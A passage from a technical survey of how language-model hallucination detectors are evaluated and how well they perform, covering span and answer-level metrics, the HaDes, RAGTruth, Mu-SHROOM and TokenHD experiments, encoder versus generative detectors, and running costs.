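A detector that marks errors as well as a typical annotator should therefore score an IoU of about 0.56 on this data and an exact span F1 below 0.3. Neither score would mean that the detector had missed half of the errors. Scoring the same held-out spans against the wider reference instead of the majority reference cuts exact span F1 by three quarters and nearly doubles Span Coverage F1.

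A detector can score above the human figure of 0.56, because a majority vote cancels out some of the individual annotators' habits and a detector can learn to predict the consensus better than any one person does. The best English entry at Mu-SHROOM had an IoU of 0.65.

Huang, He and colleagues (2025), in *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, labelled the competition's English validation answers themselves and averaged an IoU of 0.43 against the official labels. The best team member scored 0.48 and their best system 0.57. They describe their approach as having better-than-human accuracy, but the comparison favours the system because they had tuned its prompts on the official labels. They also acknowledge that the human team lacked the original reference texts and may have followed different guidelines. The result shows that the system matched the official annotators' choices more closely than the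 team did, but not that it found more errors.

Huang and colleagues also proposed MaxIoU, which scores a prediction against the annotator it matches best. If one annotator marks "1936" and another marks "in 1936", a detector that marks either span scores 1. But an unusual choice by one annotator also counts as correct, and high scores become easier to get as the number of annotators grows.

### Whole answers and spans

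For a response-level score, the usual rule is that a detector flags an answer if it marks anything in it. Let $\hat z_j$ be 1 if the detector flags answer $j$ and 0 otherwise, and let $z_j$ be 1 if the annotator found a hallucination there. Response-level F1 is then

$$F_1^{\text{resp}}=\frac{2\sum_j z_j\hat z_j}{\sum_j z_j+\sum_j \hat z_j}$$

Answer-level scoring rewards a detector for telling faulty answers from sound ones, regardless of where it marks the error. A detector that marks "503" in the bridge answer instead of "1936" gets full credit at the answer level and none at the span level.

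On RAGTruth, F1 is much lower for characters than for whole answers. The Llama 2 13B that Niu and colleagues fine-tuned scored 78.7 on whole answers and 52.7 on characters. GPT-4 Turbo, which they only prompted, scored 63.4 and 28.3. It marked 61% of the hallucinated characters, but only 18% of the characters it marked were hallucinated.

Part of the difference comes from how common hallucinations are at each level. Flagging every answer gives an F1 of 0.60 if 43% of answers are faulty, as in RAGTruth as a whole, while marking every character gives 0.08 if 4.1% of characters are hallucinated. On the business overviews, GPT-4 Turbo had a response-level F1 of 0.783, with 100% recall and 64.3% precision. Since about two thirds of these overviews contain a hallucination, it would have scored about as well by flagging all of them.

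If one marked token is enough to flag an answer, a detector that wrongly marks 1% of sound tokens would flag 73% of sound 130-token answers, assuming the false alarms are independent. In practice they tend to cluster, so the share would be lower, but longer answers are still more likely to be wrongly flagged. Requiring several marked tokens would reduce these false alarms but miss some one-word errors.

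Annotators also disagree when they label whole answers, which avoids disputes about span boundaries but not about what counts as an error. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023), three people marked the smallest spans that would need changing in each answer, and a token counted as hallucinated if two of them had marked it. Their Fleiss's kappa on whether an answer contained any hallucination was between 0.39 and 0.55, depending on the task.

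### Comparing scores from different benchmarks

The share of hallucinated text varies widely between datasets. In *SHAM-Bench*, Huang and Lane (2026) put six human-annotated datasets into a common format and found that 3% of the words in RAGTruth's summaries are hallucinated, compared with 46.6% in the older summaries that Zhou and colleagues used. If the words in each dataset are pooled, marking every word as hallucinated gives an F1 of 0.06 on RAGTruth's summaries and 0.64 on the older ones. An F1 of 0.5 would therefore be far above this baseline on RAGTruth's summaries but below it on the older ones.

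The unit of annotation also affects the score. In an example by Belikova and Rykov, the same prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00 depending on whether the labels cover characters, words, entities or sentences, though all four results would normally be called span-level scores.

Even on one dataset, two papers can report very different scores for the same kind of detector. The table compares F1 scores from two evaluations of Llama 2 13B fine-tuned on RAGTruth, both on RAGTruth's own tasks.

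| Task | Niu and colleagues | Huang and Lane |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 58.2 | 86.5 |
| Data-to-text | 53.5 | 65.4 |
| Summaries | 38.8 | 83.5 |

Niu and colleagues count characters and Huang and Lane count tokens, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain a 45-point gap on summaries. A difference in how scores are averaged could explain it. Suppose eight of ten answers contain no hallucinations and the detector marks nothing in them, while its F1 on each of the other two is 0.3. Pooling the characters of all ten answers gives an F1 of about 0.3. Scoring each answer separately, with a 1 for each correctly unmarked answer, gives an average of 0.86. The higher figures are consistent with per-answer averaging, because the gap is smallest on data-to-text, where the fewest answers are free of hallucinations.

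There is no obvious standard benchmark for comparing detectors. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) checked existing benchmarks against a list of desirable properties and found none that had them all. Detectors can be ranked only when they have been run on the same answers and scored with the same labels, measure and method of averaging.

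## BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet without a source text: the HaDes experiments

Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on the same HaDes passages with the same labels and measures, so the three can be ranked. Each model received a Wikipedia passage containing replaced words, without a source text, and had to decide whether one given replacement was a hallucination. The highest accuracy was 72.8%, compared with about 53% for always answering "not hallucinated".

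### Replacing words in Wikipedia passages

The passages are opening paragraphs of English Wikipedia articles, each at least five sentences long. A program altered them in three steps:

1. It blanked out random words from the third sentence onwards, taking names as a whole and skipping very common words. The first two sentences stayed intact to provide some sound context.
2. BERT base filled each blank with one of its ten likeliest choices, excluding the original word.
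3. The program made 20 altered versions of each passage and kept the one with the highest probability under GPT-2, an early decoder from OpenAI. This removed versions that read badly.

One passage is about Operation Valkyrie, a German emergency plan from the Second World War that plotters modified for use against the SS and the Nazi leadership. In the altered version, forced labourers are "employed by" German factories instead of "working in" them, and the plotters intend "to directly attack" the SS instead of to "disarm" it. Annotators accepted the first replacement and labelled the second a hallucination. The passage has about a dozen replacements, so a detector judges each one with all the others as context.

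Annotators saw the original beside the altered passage and judged whether each replacement matched it in fact and meaning. Four people judged each replacement, or up to six if the first four disagreed. Liu, Zhang and colleagues kept the 10,954 of 12,719 replacements on which the annotators reached a consensus, and 54.5% of these are hallucinated. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.87. This figure probably covers only the replacements they kept, since the published shares of unanimous and split votes imply an alpha of about 0.7 for the full set. Dropping the disputed cases gives cleaner labels but makes the test easier than detecting hallucinations in real text.

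### Choosing which replacements to annotate

The program produced about a million altered passages, too many to annotate. In the first rounds, about 90% of the replacements turned out to be hallucinations, and many were easy to spot. Liu, Zhang and colleagues wanted harder cases and an even balance of hallucinated and non-hallucinated replacements, so they annotated in 14 rounds, which grew from about 200 replacements to about 4,000. Before each round, they trained a BERT detector on the labels collected so far and ran it on the remaining passages. They then discarded replacements that the detector classified with very high confidence, near-synonyms of the original, and many swaps of one date or name for another.

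To balance the labels, they annotated only a fraction $s$ of the replacements that the detector flagged. Let $TP$ and $FP$ be the numbers of hallucinated and sound replacements that it flags, and $FN$ and $TN$ the numbers that it leaves unflagged. The two classes are equal when $s\,TP + FN = s\,FP + TN$, which gives

$$s=\frac{TN-FN}{TP-FP}$$

Suppose 900 of 1,000 replacements are hallucinated, and the detector flags 880 of them along with 40 of the 100 sound ones. Annotating all the unflagged replacements and a fraction $s = 40/840$ of the flagged ones, or about one in 20, gives about 62 of each class. The true counts are unknown before annotation, so Liu, Zhang and colleagues estimated the detector's error rates from the previous round.

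Because of this selection, HaDes consists largely of cases on which a BERT detector was unsure, and detectors would probably be more accurate on randomly chosen replacements. The selection also removed many errors of the kind that matter most in factual answers, such as changing 1932 to 1936. This error is obvious to an annotator who can see the original, but it may be the hardest kind to detect without it, because the sentence reads equally well with either year.

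### Why the annotators needed the original

Liu, Zhang and colleagues first tried to annotate text written by GPT-3. The annotators had no original to compare it with and struggled to agree, so the dataset would have been small. People can more easily judge whether a replacement agrees with the original, and they do so consistently.

The detector, however, still has to answer the harder question. The examples below show what it could go on.

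| What could reveal the error | Altered text | Original word |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist knowledge | A deputy major-general has "the acting rank of brigadier general" | major |
| Common sense | Tax on a retirement scheme is not due until benefits "are received at death" | retirement |
| The topic | A newspaper calls a furniture maker one of the "leading businessmen" of 2019 | chair makers |
| Earlier text | A man who raced as a cyclist from 1985 to 1987 "was born in April, 1992" | died |

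The cyclist's date of birth contradicts the text before it, so a careful reader would catch the error. The furniture maker could well have been a leading businessman, and only the original shows that the newspaper called him something else. Some HaDes labels may therefore be impossible to predict from the altered passage alone. Liu, Zhang and colleagues did not measure how well people do without the original, so there is no human score to compare with the encoders' 72%.

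### Accuracy with text on both sides

The table gives the results on the 1,200 test replacements, in percent. The detector received the whole passage for the first two columns of scores, and only the text up to and including the replacement for the last two.

| Detector | Accuracy, whole passage | AUROC, whole passage | Accuracy, preceding text | AUROC, preceding text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | 71.9 | 78.6 | 71.0 | 78.8 |
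| RoBERTa large | 72.8 | 78.7 | 70.7 | 77.1 |
| XLNet large | 72.3 | 78.9 | 70.1 | 76.6 |
| GPT-2 medium | – | – | 71.6 | 77.7 |
| Logistic regression on word features | 62.3 | – | – | – |
| Support vector machine on word features | 63.7 | – | – | – |

Given the whole passage, none of the three encoders is clearly better than the others. BERT and RoBERTa differ by less than one point in accuracy, and on a test of this size, an accuracy of 72% has a margin of error of about 2.5 points. XLNet flags fewer replacements than BERT. It finds 63.6% of the hallucinations with a precision of 74.1%, whereas BERT finds 72.6% with a precision of 69.3%. Their AUROCs are almost equal, so moving the threshold would probably remove most of this difference.

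RoBERTa's improved pretraining added 3.6 points on MNLI but only 0.9 on HaDes. One reason may be that the encoders were frozen, with only a small network trained on top. This configuration worked best for BERT, and Liu, Zhang and colleagues used it for the other models too because tuning each one separately brought only marginal gains. The results therefore show how well hallucination can be predicted from the pretrained vectors, but not how well each encoder could learn the task with all its layers trained on more labels.

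The detectors' probabilities are only moderately informative. Their mean squared error is about 0.19 for all three encoders, where 0 is perfect and a detector that always predicted 50% would get 0.25.

### Detection during generation

Liu, Zhang and colleagues call detection "offline" when the classifier uses the whole passage and "online" when it uses only the preceding text. Offline detection is for checking finished text, while online detection would let a system suppress a false word before generating more text based on it.

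GPT-2 had the highest online accuracy, 0.6 points above BERT. Liu, Zhang and colleagues repeated the training five times and found that GPT-2's lead over each encoder was statistically significant. Repeating the training only rules out chance differences between runs, so the order could still change on other passages. BERT also had a higher AUROC than GPT-2. If GPT-2's advantage is real, it is probably because GPT-2 was trained to predict words from left to right, so text that stops at the word being classified resembles its training input. The encoders were trained with text on both sides of a word, and because they were frozen, they could not adapt to the missing text after it.

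Removing the later text lowered the encoders' accuracy by 0.9 to 2.2 points but did not lower BERT's AUROC. The amount of context mattered more than which side it came from. When Liu, Zhang and colleagues cut BERT's input to a window around the replacement, its performance rose quickly up to a context length of about 80 and then levelled off. The gap between offline and online detection was widest at about 75 and disappeared below 20 and above 150. The researchers suggest that very short contexts contain too little information on either side, while a long preceding text may already contain enough.

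In their review *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2024) warn that the detector may therefore underperform on short texts. Many chatbot answers are just a sentence or two long.

Newer detectors that are not encoders also benefit from later text. In *Enhancing Hallucination Detection via Future Context* (2025), the detector identified false sentences better as it received more of the sentences that followed. When no later text was available, it could write a continuation itself, which helped with Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 but not clearly with Qwen 2.5. *DRIFT* (2026) measured how much detection suffers when the decision is made early, using Qwen2.5-7B's answers to multi-step questions. AUROC for whole answers was only 4.9 points higher with the complete answer than with its first 5%, so most of the available signal was present almost from the start.

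Encoders are also less practical for online detection because each new word changes the context of all the earlier ones, so the encoder has to process the text again. A decoder can reuse its earlier computation. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) use the generator's own internal states to label tokens as it writes, without a separate reading model. They look for false entities, such as invented names, because an entity has clear boundaries and can be checked as soon as it appears, while a full claim may not be complete until the end of the sentence. With small trainable additions to the generator's layers, their detector reached an AUROC of 0.90 on Llama-3.3-70B. Unlike an encoder, it needs access to the generator's internals.

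### What takes the place of a source

Besides checking coherence and drawing on knowledge stored in pretraining, a detector without a source can exploit clues that have nothing to do with truth, such as the type of word. The two simple classifiers in the table show how far such clues go. Their input was a handful of features of the replaced words:

- the average probability and the entropy under BERT base, where entropy measures how evenly BERT spreads its probability over possible words
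- two statistics based on how often words occur and occur together
- the part of speech, and whether the words are a named entity (a person, place, date or similar)

With these features alone, the classifiers were right 62% to 64% of the time, roughly halfway between the 53% baseline and the encoders.

Word type is a strong clue in HaDes. About two thirds of the replaced verbs were not hallucinated, probably because verbs such as "make" and "create" are often interchangeable. Named entities made up about a tenth of all replacements, and over 90% of them were hallucinated, since a different name is rarely a synonym. If the proportions are the same in the test set, a rule that flags every named entity and nothing else would be about 61% accurate, almost as good as the two classifiers. In ordinary generated text, where most names are correct, the same rule would mainly produce false alarms.

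The encoders' further eight to ten points must come from coherence, stored knowledge or subtler clues, and the experiment can't separate these. BERT wrote both the hallucinated and the non-hallucinated replacements, so recognizing its style, a clue that often spoils datasets with inserted errors, doesn't help a detector tell them apart.

### The odd result for word probability

In HaDes, hallucinated words had an average probability under BERT base more than four times that of non-hallucinated words, the opposite of what one might expect. Liu, Zhang and colleagues suggest that machine-written text is distributed differently from human text and that overconfident output tends to be hallucinated. This can't be the full explanation, because the hallucinated and non-hallucinated replacements are both machine-written.

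The way BERT made the replacements may explain it better. Where the context makes the original word obvious, that word takes nearly all the probability, so any replacement has a very low one. But the replacement is often a near-synonym and so counts as sound. Where the context allows many different words, replacements are more probable and more likely to change the meaning. This would also fit the average entropy, which was 2.58 for hallucinated words and 1.78 for sound ones.

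In both classes, the standard deviation is more than four times the mean, so a few very probable words could account for the difference between the averages.

The finding says little about uncertainty-based methods, because these probabilities come from an encoder that filled blanks and not from a generator.

### From replaced words to generated answers

Liu, Zhang and colleagues applied their BERT detector to one GPT-3 passage about Canada's census of agriculture. The detector assigned a high risk to "greenhouse gas emission" and "complete enumeration", neither of which was in the census questionnaire. This is encouraging, but it is only an illustration, since it covers a single passage and has no score. *UHGEval* (2023) objects that altering correct text produces different errors from those models make when they write freely.

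A later test on real answers gave poor results. In *Consistency Is the Key*, Gupta, Panicker and colleagues (2025) ran the published HaDes code on answers by Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to three sets of factual questions. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is close to AP, ranged from 0.46 to 0.69. HaDes ranked last of six methods in three of the six comparisons. It is unclear whether they tested an encoder, because they describe HaDes as a method based on word probabilities, parts of speech and similar features. They may have run one of the simple classifiers instead. The scores are also hard to interpret because the paper doesn't give the share of wrong answers.

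Training on real answers works better, even with very few of them. For Mu-SHROOM, Hailemariam, Maldonado Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *LCTeam at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa on about 450 labelled answers in ten languages. The input was the question and the answer, without a source. These are the IoU scores of the large version, which they trained after the competition:

| Language | XLM-RoBERTa without a source | Best competition entry |
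|---|---|---|
| English | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Spanish | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| German | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Chinese | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Italian | 0.72 | 0.79 |

The English score is not far below the 0.56 that Belikova and Rykov measured for individual annotators. However, a detector may not need factual knowledge to do well on this data. For example, all the annotators marked the year 1625 in an answer to a question about when the Swedish Navy was founded. A detector could mark it too without having the right date, because the year is the part that answers the question.

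The detector also broke spans into fragments. In Chinese, the reference labels averaged about 11 spans with a mean length of 34 characters, while the detector produced about 138 spans with a mean length of 1.6. In an English answer, it marked the French department "Haute-Loire" as three pieces and missed some characters between them. Fragmentation is the weakness of classifying each token separately, and 450 answers may be too few for an encoder to learn where spans usually start and end.

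### TokenHD: mathematical solutions without a source

TokenHD, by Min and colleagues, is a more recent and much larger attempt to label tokens without a source text. It uses Qwen3 decoders with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on GPT-4o-mini's solutions to math problems. The detector receives a problem and its solution and scores each token of the solution. The table shows token-level F1 on solutions with errors. "Prompted" means that the same Qwen3 model was asked to quote the errors without being trained for the task.

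| Base model | Math-500, prompted | Math-500, trained | Olympiad problems, prompted | Olympiad problems, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 9.9 | 63.6 | 8.4 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 24.0 | 64.4 | 19.5 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.2 | 64.6 | 39.4 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.5 | 64.6 | 46.0 | 68.5 |

Training mattered far more than size. Even the smallest trained detector did better than prompted GPT-4.1 (46.6 and 49.8), but it did worse than o4-mini (71.4 and 70.3). The small differences between the trained models deserve little weight, because the 8B detector scored 60.7 and 65.4 when Min and colleagues checked it separately at the same thresholds.

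Min and colleagues gave hallucinated tokens more weight in the loss. If 5% of tokens are hallucinated, an error on one of them counts 19 times as much as an error on any other token. This weighting improved F1 on all four mathematical benchmarks, whereas heavy weighting had hurt precision in the RAGTruth experiments of Liu, He and colleagues. The results may differ because Min and colleagues compared the weighted and unweighted losses at about the same rate of false alarms, which cancels the weighted loss's tendency to mark too many tokens.

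TokenHD's task is also easier than HaDes in one important respect. A mathematical problem usually contains everything needed to check its solution, so the detector can find an error by following the reasoning. Reasoning alone can't supply a fact such as the year the Swedish Navy was founded. What the 8B detector learned from mathematics carried over only partly to other subjects. It scored between 64 and 66 on questions about science and finance, which were not in its training data, but only 49.4 and 41.3 on two sets of programming problems.

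Min and colleagues report that Qwen3 worked better as a base model than Qwen2.5 or Llama 3, but they give no results for encoders like BERT. We therefore can't tell from their scores whether an encoder of similar size could learn to check a chain of reasoning.

Another experiment tested whether the labels help a generator correct itself. GPT-4o-mini had up to three attempts to fix each of its own wrong solutions to Math-500 problems. When told only that the solution was wrong, it corrected 16.9% of them. It corrected 19.9% when TokenHD's suspected errors were marked in the text, and 20.3% with the reference labels. Better detection could therefore have added almost nothing here, since GPT-4o-mini usually failed to fix an error even when the error was marked.

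## Accuracy and running cost when a source text is supplied

A fine-tuned encoder that is given the source text is fairly good at identifying answers that contain unsupported text, but less good at marking that text. On RAGTruth, the large version of LettuceDetect (396 million parameters, released in February 2025) has a response-level F1 of 79.2 and a character-level F1 of 58.9. The best generative detector of late 2026 reaches 84.8 and 63.3, but it has ten times as many parameters and must generate several hundred tokens for each answer.

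### Deciding which answers are faulty

Annotators found unsupported text in 34.9% of RAGTruth's 2,700 test answers. The table gives response-level F1 for detectors from 2023 to early 2025, taken from Niu and colleagues, Belyi and colleagues, and Kovács and Recski. The first row is calculated from the share of faulty answers in each task.

| Detector | Question answering | Data-to-text | Summaries | All tasks |
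|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging every answer | 30.2 | 78.3 | 37.0 | 51.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, prompted | 30.8 | 77.4 | 37.1 | 52.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompted | 45.6 | 78.3 | 47.6 | 63.4 |
| Luna | 51.3 | 75.9 | 52.5 | 65.4 |
| LettuceDetect-base | 65.5 | 87.9 | 50.5 | 76.1 |
| Llama 2 13B, fine-tuned | 68.2 | 88.1 | 59.1 | 78.7 |
| LettuceDetect-large | 70.2 | 88.5 | 59.7 | 79.2 |
| RAG-HAT | 74.8 | 91.6 | 67.6 | 83.9 |

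GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than a detector that flags every answer. GPT-4 Turbo missed 2% of the faulty answers, but more than half of its flags were false alarms. The published F1 for GPT-4 Turbo on question answering is probably a misprint, since the published precision and recall give an F1 of 48.6.

Luna was only two points ahead of GPT-4 Turbo, and on the business overviews it scored lower than flagging every answer would have. Belyi and colleagues had trained it only on question answering, so its training data included no overviews or summaries. Its training labels were also coarse, because GPT-4 Turbo had labeled whole sentences, and every token in a sentence counted as unsupported if any part of the sentence lacked support. Kovács and Recski trained LettuceDetect on RAGTruth's own training answers, so its 14-point lead over Luna reflects better-matched data as well as a newer encoder.

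LettuceDetect-large also scored half a point higher than the fine-tuned Llama 2, which has about 33 times as many parameters. This difference is too small to matter. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) retrained the same Llama model with several random seeds, and one run had a precision of 80.8%, a recall of 78.5% and an F1 of 79.6. RAG-HAT, the leader at the time, is a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters, trained to detect and describe each hallucination.

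The overall scores depend heavily on the business overviews, which account for 579 of the 943 faulty answers. On the other two tasks combined, LettuceDetect-large has an F1 of about 65. It misses roughly one in three faulty answers, and about one in three of its flags is a false alarm. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* likewise found that no detector it tested, including fine-tuned ones, reached an F1 of 70 on naturally occurring hallucinations in answers based on retrieved documents. On its new dataset, F1 fell by 9 to 23 points when the source was longer than 5,000 characters. That is only about 1,000 tokens, so accuracy drops well before a source exceeds ModernBERT's input limit.

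LettuceDetect-large is also weaker on answers from stronger generators. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) reports its AUROC for each of RAGTruth's six generators: 0.73 for GPT-3.5 and 0.77 for GPT-4, compared with 0.82 to 0.89 for the Llama 2 models and Mistral. Since AUROC doesn't depend on how common faulty answers are, the GPT models' errors seem to be harder to recognize as well as rarer. However, each GPT figure is based on fewer than 50 faulty answers.

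### Marking the unsupported text

The next table shows character-level F1. The figures for GPT-5, o3 and the two Qwen3 detectors come from *SOPO* (Dong, Bai and colleagues, 2026), and the others from the papers already named.

| Detector | Question answering | Data-to-text | Summaries | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompted | 32.6 | 28.2 | 24.1 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 44.4 | 45.7 | 36.5 | 42.9 |
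| o3, prompted | 49.9 | 55.2 | 48.5 | 51.8 |
| Llama 2 13B, fine-tuned | 58.2 | 53.5 | 38.8 | 52.7 |
| LettuceDetect-base | 61.5 | 57.4 | 36.7 | 55.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 59.5 | 60.5 | 52.3 | 58.7 |
| LettuceDetect-large | 64.4 | 60.0 | 44.6 | 58.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained with SOPO | 63.9 | 66.0 | 55.7 | 63.3 |

The encoders perform poorly on summaries. LettuceDetect-large marks 62% of the hallucinated characters in question answering but only 35% in summaries. Its precision is above 60% on both, so it mostly fails by leaving errors unmarked.

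GPT-5, by contrast, marks 71% of the hallucinated characters, more than any fine-tuned detector in the table, but only 31% of what it marks is labelled as hallucinated. Some of these apparent false alarms may be real errors. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) reports that RAGTruth's annotators left many hallucinated spans unmarked, and describes two re-annotated versions, one of which covers 408 examples with much fuller labels. A detector fine-tuned on RAGTruth can learn to miss the same kinds of spans, so its lead over prompted models partly reflects agreement with the annotators' habits. GPT-5 also scored slightly lower than the smaller GPT-5-mini, which had an F1 of 44.2, and this may be a sign of the same labelling problem.

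### A detector that reasons before it answers

The detector with the highest character-level score writes out a chain of reasoning and then lists the hallucinated spans. Dong and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B, a decoder with four billion parameters, and trained it in two stages:

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote several analyses for each of 5,090 RAGTruth training answers. Dong and colleagues kept the analyses whose final spans best matched the human labels and fine-tuned Qwen3 on them.
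2. Qwen3 then practised on the other 10,000 answers through reinforcement learning, with its character-level F1 as the reward. Correctly listing no spans earned the full reward of 1.

Ordinary reinforcement learning makes little progress on hard examples because when every attempt scores zero, there is no way to tell which attempts were better. Dong and colleagues therefore added a teacher, a larger Qwen3 model that is given the correct labels. When an attempt scored below 0.6, the teacher usually pointed out the faulty step and asked a leading question without revealing the answer, and the detector tried again. The detector had up to six turns, but each extra turn reduced the reward, so a correct first attempt earned the most. In the test, it had one attempt and no teacher.

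Over ten runs on the test set, the average F1 was 63.3 with the teacher and 59.5 with ordinary reinforcement learning. Without the teacher, a four-billion-parameter model that reasons at length was about as accurate as LettuceDetect-large. Dong and colleagues trained each version only once, so the teacher's advantage could differ in another training run.

SOPO improved the marking of hallucinated spans much more than the flagging of whole answers. It raised response-level F1 from 84.7, with supervised fine-tuning alone, to only 84.8. On question answering and summaries combined, the SOPO detector has a response-level F1 of about 72, seven points higher than LettuceDetect-large. LettuceDetect-large, an encoder, still has a slightly higher character-level score on question answering.

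A larger generative model is not always more accurate than an encoder. Yamada and Arase fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to list hallucinated spans. Its character-level F1 was 47.6 on summaries, three points above LettuceDetect-large, but 39.8 on question answering, 25 points below LettuceDetect-large. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Llama, which was trained for one pass over about 8,000 answers, while LettuceDetect was trained for six passes over 15,090.

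Yamada and Arase also built an encoder-based detector that shows users where in the source to check an answer. It hides a token of the answer and looks for the source token whose vector best matches the gap. If no source token matches well, it marks the answer token as hallucinated. Character-level F1 was 54.8 for question answering and 40.3 for summaries, both lower than LettuceDetect-large's scores. One of the researchers judged 588 words that were not hallucinated and found that for 77% of them, the best match was the evidence itself or lay in a relevant sentence. The method missed 32 of 41 words that contradicted the source, perhaps because a wrong number still resembles the right one.

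### Code, tool output and structured documents

RAGTruth's sources are short and mostly ordinary prose. Kovács and colleagues extended the task to code and other structured material with their dataset of inserted errors. The code examples start from SWE-bench, which pairs real GitHub issues with the fixes that resolved them. The correct answer is the actual fix, shown as a complete function, a few changed lines or an editing instruction. Gemma 4 31B then proposed an error that either changed what the code does, for example through a wrong value or an extra side effect, or replaced a real method or argument with a plausible one that does not exist. The test code comes from 12 repositories that do not appear in the training data.

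Kovács and colleagues trained three detectors on this data combined with RAGTruth and PsiloQA. One is mmBERT, an encoder with 307 million parameters. The other two, Qwen3.5-2B and LFM2.5-8B, are generative models trained to list the hallucinated spans and their types. The table gives character-level F1.

| Test material | Answers | mmBERT | Qwen3.5-2B | LFM2.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 2,015 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 50.7 |
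| Tool output | 617 | 58.8 | 71.9 | 69.2 |
| Research papers | 440 | 57.9 | 74.9 | 67.0 |
| Software READMEs | 641 | 75.1 | 86.6 | 80.4 |
| Wikipedia | 1,388 | 70.8 | 81.7 | 78.9 |
| PsiloQA | 2,897 | 71.4 | 73.2 | 71.4 |
| RAGTruth | 2,700 | 52.8 | 57.4 | 55.7 |
| All | 10,698 | 64.2 | 68.9 | 65.0 |

The original LettuceDetect-large scored only 17.2 on the code, with a precision of 11%. Very large prompted models did little better, with Nemotron 3 Ultra (550 billion parameters) reaching 21.6 and gpt-oss-120b 21.2. They often flagged correct new code because it did not appear in the source. A statement in a summary that is missing from the source is usually an error, but a bug fix has to contain something new, so the detector must judge whether the new code does what the user asked and uses functions that exist.

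Most of the improvement on code came from suitable training data. The mmBERT encoder has fewer parameters than LettuceDetect-large but scored 34 points higher, and Qwen3.5-2B scored nine points above mmBERT. Qwen's lead over mmBERT was largest on the five sources with inserted errors, at 9 to 17 points. On PsiloQA and RAGTruth, where the errors are natural, its lead was two and five points, respectively. A developer checking real prose answers can therefore expect a smaller benefit from switching to a generative detector than the overall scores suggest.

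On RAGTruth, Qwen3.5-2B scored higher than LettuceDetect-large at flagging answers that contain hallucinations (81.8 against 79.2) but lower at marking the hallucinated spans (57.4 against 58.9). The new mmBERT encoder scored six points lower than LettuceDetect-large at marking spans, so the older encoder is still more accurate for English prose. The mmBERT encoder is smaller and multilingual, and its training also had to cover code and tool output.

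The second LettuceDetect release offers Qwen3.5-2B as an alternative to a pair of encoders, an mmBERT detector that finds hallucinated spans and a second encoder that labels their error types. KR Labs reports that Qwen scores 58.5 and the pair 46.1 when a span counts only if its broad type is also correct. The second encoder labels 82% of spans correctly when it is given the correct spans, so many of the pair's errors must come from the detector.

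### Why a generative detector can be more accurate

Size is one likely reason, since Qwen3.5-2B has more than six times as many parameters as mmBERT. But it can't be the only one, because LFM2.5-8B is larger still and did no better than the encoder on code or PsiloQA.

A longer input limit may also have helped Qwen3.5-2B on the code examples, which have long sources. It could take 32,768 tokens, while mmBERT could take 8,192. Kovács and colleagues did not test the two models with the same limit, so it is unclear how much of the gap on code this explains.

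A generative detector quotes whole phrases, which avoids the fragments that token-by-token classification can produce. It can also take into account the spans it has already listed and reason about the source before answering. Reinforcement learning can optimize F1 over the complete list of spans, whereas an encoder's usual loss is an average over individual tokens. The published experiments don't measure the effects of these advantages separately.

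When a model generates the spans as text, software has to find each quoted phrase in the answer to recover its position, as KR Labs explains in its description of the Qwen detector. The search fails if the model misquotes the answer, and the position is ambiguous if the phrase occurs twice. The generated output also has no probability for each token, so developers cannot adjust a threshold.

Rathmayr and colleagues wanted such a score in order to combine detectors, and kept the original LettuceDetect-large for this reason. Their second detector uses a larger language model without having it generate anything. The model reads the source, question and answer once, and a simple classifier estimates from the average of the answer tokens' vectors in a middle layer whether the answer contains a hallucination. The results for whole answers on RAGTruth were:

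| Detector | AUROC | F1 at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect-large | 0.864 | 79.2 |
| Classifier on Qwen2.5 14B | 0.894 | 76.3 |
| Both combined | 0.924 | 82.0 |

The combination roughly matches Qwen3.5-2B at flagging answers. However, Rathmayr and colleagues chose the weights of the two scores on the test set, and equal weights gave an F1 of 80.4. Asking the language models whether an answer was unsupported worked much worse, with an AUROC of 0.73 at best. The vectors evidently contain information that the models do not use well when asked directly. The added classifier gives only one score per answer, so it does not help locate the error.

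### Speed and hardware

An encoder needs only one pass over the source and answer, while a generative detector processes the same input and then produces its output token by token. The published timings are only roughly comparable because they come from different machines, inputs and batching methods.

| Detector | Hardware | Time per answer | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect-base | A100 GPU | 53 ms | RAGTruth test set |
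| LettuceDetect-large | A100 GPU | 81 ms | RAGTruth test set |
| Classifier on a 3B to 14B model | A100 GPU | 60–198 ms | RAGTruth test set |
| Qwen3-4B, trained with SOPO | not stated | 254 ms | RAGTruth, 32 requests at once |
| mmBERT | H200 GPU | 8.8 ms | PsiloQA, batches of 256 |
| Prompted models, 7B to 120B | H200 GPU | 990–3,000 ms | PsiloQA |
| HaluGate's token detector | CPU | 45 ms (median) | tool output |

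Processing answers in batches makes a large difference to these timings. Kovács and Recski report that LettuceDetect processes 30 to 60 answers per second on one GPU, or 17 to 33 ms each, which is faster than the A100 timings in the table. They probably processed several answers together. The 8.8 ms for mmBERT in *DeepPavlov Strikes Back* (Nikolaev, Ionov and colleagues, 2026) is also an average over a large batch. At that rate, a batch of 256 answers takes over two seconds. That delay matters to a user waiting for one answer, but not when checking a stored collection.

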